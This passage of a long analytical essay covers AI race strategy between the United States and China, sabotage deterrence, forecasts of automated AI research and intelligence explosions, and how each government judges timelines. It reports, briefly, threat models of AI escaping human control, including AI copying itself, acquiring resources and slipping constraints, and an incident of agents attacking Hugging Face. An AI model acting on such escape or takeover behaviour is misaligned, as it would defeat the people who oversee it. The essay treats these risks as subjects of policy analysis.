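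A close rival, though, might need only to delay the leader. If China is six months behind and sabotage sets America back by six months, America loses its lead. China would have to avoid similar damage to its own projects, and it might have to repeat the sabotage a few months later. Russia, which has no comparable AI industry, would gain only time. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in that position might choose war if it could neither disrupt the leading project nor steal its models.

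Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government that gives in loses its AI project, while one that ignores the threat loses it only if the sabotage works, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even then, because the racer has to spend money on protection, may choose less provocative methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. This is a more modest claim than the name MAIM suggests, since the threat would only slow a determined racer and justify stronger action against it.

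In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) were sceptical for other reasons. They doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were only months apart, or that governments would see far enough ahead to take drastic action. In a later review, Delaney gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it attacked, he gave a 60 percent chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

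Delaney's individual figures are guesses, but together they imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and America does not back down. That is two-thirds as likely as the outcome that supporters of MAIM hope for.

The choice between racing and MAIM also affects how a country should build its data centres. Delaney suggests that a country that prefers MAIM should put them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It should also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can see inside a project and hack it has less reason to bomb it. A country that prefers racing should harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American laboratories fits the racing approach. It would protect the American lead from theft, but China would have to guess how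 large that lead was.

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Both are easier to monitor than research inside a laboratory, and a rival would have time to respond whether a recursion took weeks or years. But governments would have to threaten force over them before any system had proved dangerous.

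## How soon and how fast: the evidence as of late 2026, and choosing under uncertainty

The time a rival or a regulator would have in which to react depends on when AI takes over AI research and how fast AI improves afterwards. Nobody knows the date or the speed, and forecasts of the date range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What each date refers to

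Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. He relies partly on tests by METR, which show that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete alone has grown exponentially for years. Growth may now be faster, but it is hard to tell because the best models are too capable for the test to measure well.

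He also looks at revenue. Automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and he expects AGI to arrive when AI companies earn well below that. If OpenAI's revenue kept roughly tripling each year, it would reach that level by the early 2030s. Its revenue has since stalled at about $50 billion a year for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), though two months of data are weak evidence of a trend over years.

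OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though ambitious targets also help a company attract investors and staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a system that would work under human supervision, which is less than the full automation Kokotajlo has in mind. By its own measurements, the company had just met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

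In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about a much broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Both medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they leave out the chance that it comes later or never.

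Kokotajlo and the panel could both be right, even though they seem to be two decades apart. AI might run its own research from 2028 while a few occupations are not fully automated until the 2040s. The panel's date depends on whichever occupation is hardest to automate, and AI research may be one of the easier ones. Today's AI needs far more data than people do to learn a skill, but developers can generate huge amounts of data about AI research.

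The 2028 and 2047 dates come from different people, and the panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face and before most of the evidence below. The 19 years between the dates are therefore not an estimate of how long takeoff would last.

Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, measuring takeoff by how many years' worth of progress in physical technology the world makes each year. Suppose that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think software would improve for some months and then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain, which would take years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or merely keep its old pace. People in all three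 groups can predict "AGI in 2028" and still disagree about whether to slow down.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

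If the odds of success kept rising at that rate, agents would reach 90 percent on both kinds of task in early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date. But that projection is based on only two data points. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and a few hours' work is much easier than a project that lasts months.

The agents are also much better at some tasks than others. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what they did. If AI did 80 percent of a project ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole project would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on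 the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Spending has grown much faster than success. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But spending measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much they discover.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the fullest outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. It estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About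 Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

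The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It also describes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

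Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, research labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If compute rises in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and compute accounts for nearly half of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's own share below 50 percent and concludes that limiting research compute would be a good way to slow progress.

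Kaplan's account supports both sides. He wrote in December that better algorithms have driven most recent gains. If so, AI may be able to speed up progress before new factories are built. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He added that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train its models, which suggests that a foreign government could not judge a laboratory's progress just by counting its chips.

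The supply of compute is still growing quickly, but growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026). Epoch expects this growth to slow too.

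Future evidence may be less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The feedback condition

Faster research leads to an intelligence explosion only if each gain in AI ability yields more research progress than the next gain requires.

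Toby Ord sets out the standard model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it gets from each unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. Once AI does all the research, the supply of research labour is C × A, and A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. With a fixed amount of compute, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

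The table uses invented values to show how much this matters. In each row, A's first doubling takes six months, and ten doublings make A about a thousand times as large.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | The same | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 15% longer | 121 months |

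Takeoff can take years even when the condition is met. In the second row, growth speeds up forever, yet a thousandfold improvement takes almost three years. Small errors in λ or β also change the answer a lot, and nobody can measure either precisely.

In this formula, A becomes infinite on a definite date whenever λ is greater than β. Nobody expects that to happen literally, and Ord thinks even the tendency towards it is less likely than the formula implies. An AI has to design, train and test its successor, so improvement comes in steps rather than continuously. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He proves that growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

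His example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the research that makes chips faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, chip speed eventually doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. That is far faster than today, but a rival six months behind would still have chips a quarter as fast as the leader's, which is not a hopeless gap.

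Amodei's proposed waiting period would set a minimum time between generations of frontier models, but it would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last.

Ord expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as it approaches some limit. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, because even without an explosion, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

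### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion would require such extraordinary growth that supporters of the hypothesis need much stronger evidence than they have given.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This shows that β is above zero, but not that it exceeds λ. The number of researchers doubled a little over four times in that period, while chip density doubled about 20 times. If denser chips had supplied the research labour, they would have supplied far more than the next doubling needed. But the comparison leaves out the increasingly expensive factories that chip progress also required, and AI software may run out of easy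 improvements sooner than chips did.

Thorstad also argues that faster growth in computing power does not mean equally fast growth in intelligence. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points at only a steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a given opponent. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general, so neither side can settle the matter from the shape of a graph. The lack of an agreed scale also weakens Kokotajlo's case, because METR's measure of task length could rise to infinity if an AI did one kind of task perfectly, even if it lacked creativity or learned slowly.

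Thorstad's best objection is about bottlenecks. Experiments need chips and electricity, and one slow step can hold up everything else. OpenAI's uneven success rates fit this objection, although METR has not yet seen a bottleneck at Anthropic. METR's evidence also doesn't show that λ is greater than β, because more chips and better models would speed up research for a while even if each gain led to a smaller one.

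Progress could still be very fast without an explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour AI can supply is growing more than twentyfold a year. If AI now did one hundredth as much useful research as all human researchers together, growth at that rate would let it match them in about 18 months, and six months later it would do four times as much as they do. Forethought therefore thinks that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely even on conservative assumptions. That forecast is less certain for medicines and machines, which people have to test in the physical world, than for software.

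On this evidence, a speed-up of AI research within a few years looks likely, and an explosion looks possible but unproven. A government has to choose a policy without knowing which it will face.

### Choosing without knowing the date or the speed

An obvious approach is to plan for the middle of the range, but this can work badly. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2047, a plan for 2037 is too late for one and too early for the other. It is better to consider each case separately, estimate how much a policy would change the outcome in it, and weigh that by how likely the case is:

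expected gain = (chance of case 1 × gain in case 1) + (chance of case 2 × gain in case 2) + …

Forethought calls the gain in each case "leverage". People who work on AI safety often say that short timelines offer the most leverage, because the danger of an AI takeover is greater and fewer people are working to prevent it. Forethought largely agrees, but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is good. Two of its researchers scored how good that future would be if AI research were automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. One gave scores of 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 (although the probabilities listed for 2045 multiply to about 0.16), and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

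The 2027 scores are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 scores are lower because China is more likely to lead by then. One of the researchers put the chance of an extreme concentration of power at about 50 percent if China dominated, compared with 10 percent if America dominated in 2035. However, the researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank 2027 first.

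By these scores, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point if AGI arrives in 2035 is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if AGI arrives in 2027. If arrival in 2027 were also half as likely as in 2035, the 2027 cut would have to be 2.6 to 3.1 points. Forethought still thinks that experts who can start work immediately may achieve that much more if AGI comes early. Donors have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well.

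The same method works for governments. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much each policy changes the chance of a good outcome in each case, in percentage points, compared with continuing current policy. Preparation here means securing laboratories, paying for safety research, developing ways to verify an agreement, and hiring officials who understand AI.

| Policy | Early AGI, fast takeoff | Early AGI, slow takeoff | Late AGI | Expected gain if the chances are 20, 30 and 50% | Expected gain if they are 50, 30 and 20% |
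|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | −6 | +1 | −1 | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| Restraint | +8 | +1 | −1 | +1.4 | +4.1 |
| Preparation | +3 | +3 | +2 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

These estimates come from an adviser who fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. An adviser with the opposite fear might swap the −6 and the +8. Both would put preparation first if an early AGI with a fast takeoff had a 20 percent chance, but at 50 percent the first would choose restraint and the second racing. Their choices start to differ at about 34 percent, provided the other two cases keep the same odds relative to each other.

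A government that thought each adviser equally likely to be right would average their estimates, so racing and restraint would both gain one point in the early, fast case. Preparation would then be the best choice however likely each case was. Racing and restraint are large bets in opposite directions, so doubt about which is right reduces the value of both, while most preparation is useful either way.

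This result depends on the numbers. Preparation deserves a score of +3 in the early, fast case only if it starts soon enough to finish. A government that only prepares also lets its laboratories keep racing, as they are in late 2026. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, officials have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

Ord's work suggests that the evidence may never show in time whether an explosion is coming, because growth over a limited period cannot prove what will happen next. If an AI's abilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, they might be heading for a vertical rise or only for very fast growth. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times. Instead of waiting for proof, a government could decide in advance how short these times would have to become, or how much research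 AI would have to do unaided, before it moved from preparing to acting.

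## Whether the United States and China believe the same timelines

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears in the AI industry, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China slows down too, which China won't do. Many people who defended American strategy to him this way admitted that they were not experts on China, so he questioned a dozen people who are.

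Whether China would slow down depends partly on when it expects AGI. A government that thinks AGI is thirty years away has little reason to race towards it or negotiate over it. But within each country, leaders, companies, researchers and the public often disagree, and most of them talk far more about how important AI is than about when AGI will arrive.

### Chinese leaders and regulators

China calls its main AI policy of recent years "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that Chinese leaders now care about it more than any other technology. Americans tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close, but Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders judge the same results without that conclusion in mind. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological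 Change to Global Governance*, similarly describes AI as primarily an advanced tool that raises productivity.

Chinese regulators have still planned for AI that escapes control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, oversaw a safety framework that included the possibility that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which describes a fast, discontinuous takeoff but gives no date for it. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

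The strongest statement so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints. Qing adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* reprinted the passage on its website eleven days later, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

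Qing states the danger directly, which is a change in tone since the summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Zhong (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Escapes Control?*, discussed the danger on the same website mainly by quoting foreigners. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines.

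The essay supports only limited conclusions, however. The warning is one sentence long and comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing gives no date and asks nobody to slow down. Qing criticises unnamed countries for their export controls and proposes building trust through easy projects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

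Starting with the weather would be sensible for a process lasting many years, but someone who expected an intelligence explosion within two years would be unlikely to start there. The essay is good evidence that Party theorists take loss of control seriously, but much weaker evidence that they think it is near.

### Chinese companies, researchers and the public

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Thompson reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, citing a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting. Moonshot also says its goal is AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs, who collected the last two remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

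Alibaba is an exception, at least in its public statements. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud-computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only a first step toward the ultimate goal, a superintelligence able to improve itself. Sheehan was skeptical, saying in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Alibaba's business would benefit from a technology that needs enormous computing power. But American laboratories also gain from predicting AGI, and a commercial motive doesn't show that either group is insincere.

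Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He told Thompson that these firms see themselves as fast followers who can let American laboratories do the hard work on alignment and security, then use the results. If so, a Chinese laboratory could expect AGI soon and still spend little on making it safe.

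Researchers in the two countries also seem to expect different routes to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists mostly expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden takeoff driven by software. Each view matches the country's existing strengths, which are robotics in China and chips in America. The two sides could therefore agree on the year AGI will arrive but disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

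There are exceptions on the Chinese side too. Thompson notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without people. The idea isn't new in China. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a scientist who argued around 2015 that nothing fundamental stopped machines from surpassing humans, partly because they could improve themselves recursively.

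Few surveys report Chinese researchers' answers separately, and those that do are old. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2018) reported a 2016 survey in which researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States. The survey took place six years before ChatGPT, and many of the Chinese graduates may have been working abroad, so it is weak evidence about opinion in 2026. It does count against the idea that Chinese researchers are naturally sceptical of AGI.

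*Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (Dreyer 2026) observes that the Chinese public seems more optimistic about AI than the American public. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September frightened many ordinary Americans, while people in China were sceptical. Someone can welcome AI and also expect it to change everything next year, so we can't infer people's timelines from their optimism. But a government faces less pressure to stop developing AI when its citizens are not frightened.

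### Washington and the American laboratories

American laboratories have given the clearest short timelines. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Pigman 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*). Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, suspects that the science fiction these developers read when young has shaped what they expect.

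Members of Congress have heard the same forecasts. In June 2025, Beall told a House committee that the race to superintelligence was unlike a normal race between two nations, because "this is humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall, 2025). Not all members seem persuaded. When House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026, he said that AI companies could regulate themselves. That position makes sense for someone who regards AI as a vital industry, but it is hard to reconcile with expecting superintelligence in the next few years.

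The administration's timelines are harder to determine. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, it's all over, as Sheehan recalls in Thompson's article. President Trump said in November that superintelligence "may be too super". Neither gave a date. The fear of losing is also older than the current forecasts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

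On this evidence, the US and Chinese governments may be closer to each other in their expectations about AI than either is to the AI companies in San Francisco. Officials in both governments treat AI as the most important technology of the age and worry publicly about losing control of it, but they mostly act as if they have time.

### What money and chips suggest

Spending seems to be better evidence of belief than statements are, because it costs more, but the American and Chinese figures are hard to compare. The backers of America's Stargate project announced a plan to put $500 billion into computing power over four years. Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Stargate's annual figure is about seven times as large, but Stargate is a consortium and Alibaba is one company. Both figures are also announced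 plans, not money already spent. China is short of advanced chips, so its companies might spend less than they would like to.

China's use of its scarce chips suggests that its government is not racing to superintelligence. Zhou describes three leading Chinese models released or updated in 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), DeepSeek's V4 Pro (about 1.6 trillion), and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (743 billion). The companies trained these models separately and let anyone download them. A government racing to superintelligence with too few chips would probably make the companies pool them, and it would not let them give away the results.

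Beijing has also sometimes put self-reliance ahead of speed. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That fits a plan to build a domestic chip industry over a decade, but makes little sense if AGI is two years away. The preference had limits, since Chinese customers bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's older chips in 2026.

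American policy has been just as mixed. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts." Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being close, and that AI progress seemed to have plateaued.

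METR's measurements at Anthropic have since made a plateau hard to believe in, but the first half of that reply still holds. The sales don't prove that officials think superintelligence is distant, because some may have hoped to keep China dependent on American technology. Others in the administration opposed the sales. A commentary from Fudan University notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could copy and leapfrog it. Zhou adds that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is an odd way for a government in a race to treat a leading laboratory.

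### Whether China is racing, and how a secret effort would look

Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI at Cambridge and calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Paul Triolo makes a similar case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He points out that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian, have few or no links to the armed forces and concentrate on civilian uses.

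That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian companies too. Triolo also wrote before Chinese laboratories made most of their statements about self-improvement. Thompson thinks people are becoming less certain that China is not pursuing AGI.

The two readings are partly about different groups. Triolo and Rendall and colleagues are most convincing about the Chinese government, and Chorzempa about the companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests a way to combine them. It argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed developers to compete in other ways. If so, some Chinese companies would like to race to AGI, but they lack the chips, and their government has not made it a national project.

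A secret project could exist without changing any of this evidence, so the lack of public signs is reassuring only if such a project would leave traces. It probably would, because leading researchers would stop publishing and travelling, companies would stop releasing their best models, and their chips would move to a few guarded sites whose electricity use no commercial service could explain.

When a country stops publishing research, it can reveal that it has a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories were still publishing models and papers in late 2026. China's proposed limits on exporting frontier models would be a step towards secrecy, but a government might want such limits for purely commercial reasons.

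One frontier training run would be easy for China to hide, because it could fit in a single data centre. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. About 32,000 chips could finish the run in 90 days. A 75-megawatt data centre that Zhou describes in Finland has room for 60,000.

An intelligence explosion would be much harder to hide, because it would also need chips for experiments and for running a huge number of automated researchers. China could supply them only by taking a large share from companies that are already short of chips, and those companies' customers would notice. Foreign observers can take some comfort in that, but less if algorithms improve so much that the whole project needs few chips.

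### When only one side expects AGI soon

Beliefs about timelines can match or differ in four ways, and each creates a different problem.

| | China expects AGI soon | China expects it much later |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States expects AGI soon** | Both have a reason to race, and both have someone to bargain with. | America can race unopposed for a while, but China sees no reason to give anything up for a deal. |
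| **The United States expects it much later** | China can race while America goes on selling it chips and neglects its own security. | Neither government races or prepares, so companies set the pace. |

If America expects AGI soon and China does not, the lack of a Chinese treaty partner may matter less than it appears. If China is not racing, America can slow down without a treaty and lose little. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a former technology executive makes this argument, calling the belief that China would keep running if America slowed down "complete BS". The fast-follower strategy partly supports his claim, because followers have less to copy when the leader slows.

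But Chinese companies would still compete for customers, and they are only about seven months behind American ones. A short American pause might therefore erase American companies' lead, even if it did no harm to the US position in the race to superintelligence. If China then changed its mind and joined that race, it would start level with the United States.

The bigger danger is a late change of mind, because beliefs about power may shift much faster than power itself. If the Chinese government ignored AGI until an American company was a few months from building it, it would then expect a decade's worth of decline all at once. Bargaining is most likely to fail when a government expects such a sudden decline. Triolo fears that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where factories make the chips those companies use. He thinks that if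 either government believes the other is ahead, that belief could matter more than which one actually is.

Each side may also watch for the wrong signs. Someone who expects AGI to come from a giant cluster of chips will pay little attention to robot factories, and someone who expects it to come from robots may miss a sudden advance in software. Qian worries that neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

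Should an American government that expects AGI soon try to convince China? A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if America races alone. If China is convinced and agrees to mutual restraint, the risk falls to 4 percent, but if China is convinced and joins the race, it rises to 20. Let q be the chance that a convinced China chooses restraint. Convincing it reduces the risk if

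4q + 20(1 − q) < 10

which means that q has to be above 62.5 percent.

That assumes China would otherwise never find out. If China has a 50 percent chance of working out the timeline by itself and then racing, the risk from saying nothing is 15 percent, and q only has to be slightly above 31 percent. The case for telling China early gets stronger as China becomes more likely to eventually learn the timeline anyway.

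American officials and companies usually say both that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and that nobody knows how to control it. The first claim gives Chinese leaders a reason to race and the second gives them a reason to talk, so much depends on which one gets through to them.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes the likely result as a technological security dilemma. American restrictions make China try harder to become self-reliant, and Chinese progress then seems to justify more restrictions, so the conflict can escalate even if neither side wants it to.

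### Why a call to slow down can look like containment

When Amodei published his call for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese state media treated it as an attempt to keep China behind. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by Sputnik, quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only hamper global governance.

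These comments serve Chinese interests, but the suspicion behind them has some basis. The essay that proposed a slowdown also proposed tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese laboratories that train their models on American models' answers. A freeze in both countries today would keep China about seven months behind. With tighter chip controls as well, China would be further behind when the freeze ended.

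Earlier events had prepared Chinese readers to assume bad motives. In May 2026, during a meeting between Trump and Xi, Anthropic published a paper on AI leadership that advised Washington to slow China's progress. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected to both the timing and the advice. In June the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) likened the demand to Cold War tactics. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes such moves as part of a campaign that goes back to the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei.

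Chinese officials also see American models as a danger to China in particular. The day before The Straits Times' report, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. A slowdown would not remove that threat if the Americans kept those models.

Zhang thinks Chinese analysts miss how sincerely many Americans believe what they say, because they study balance sheets and opinion polls to find out what American companies really want. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee: AI could multiply national power, so democracies should lead in it and therefore restrict China's chips. The attendee found this almost too simple to believe.

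More statements are unlikely to remove the suspicion, because sincere and insincere laboratories would make the same ones. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American laboratory sincerely wants a slowdown. If sincere and insincere laboratories are equally likely to publish an essay asking for one, the essay should leave the official's estimate at 20 percent. But if a sincere laboratory has a 50 percent chance of delaying its next model and an insincere one has only a 10 percent chance, a delay should raise the estimate to 56 percent.

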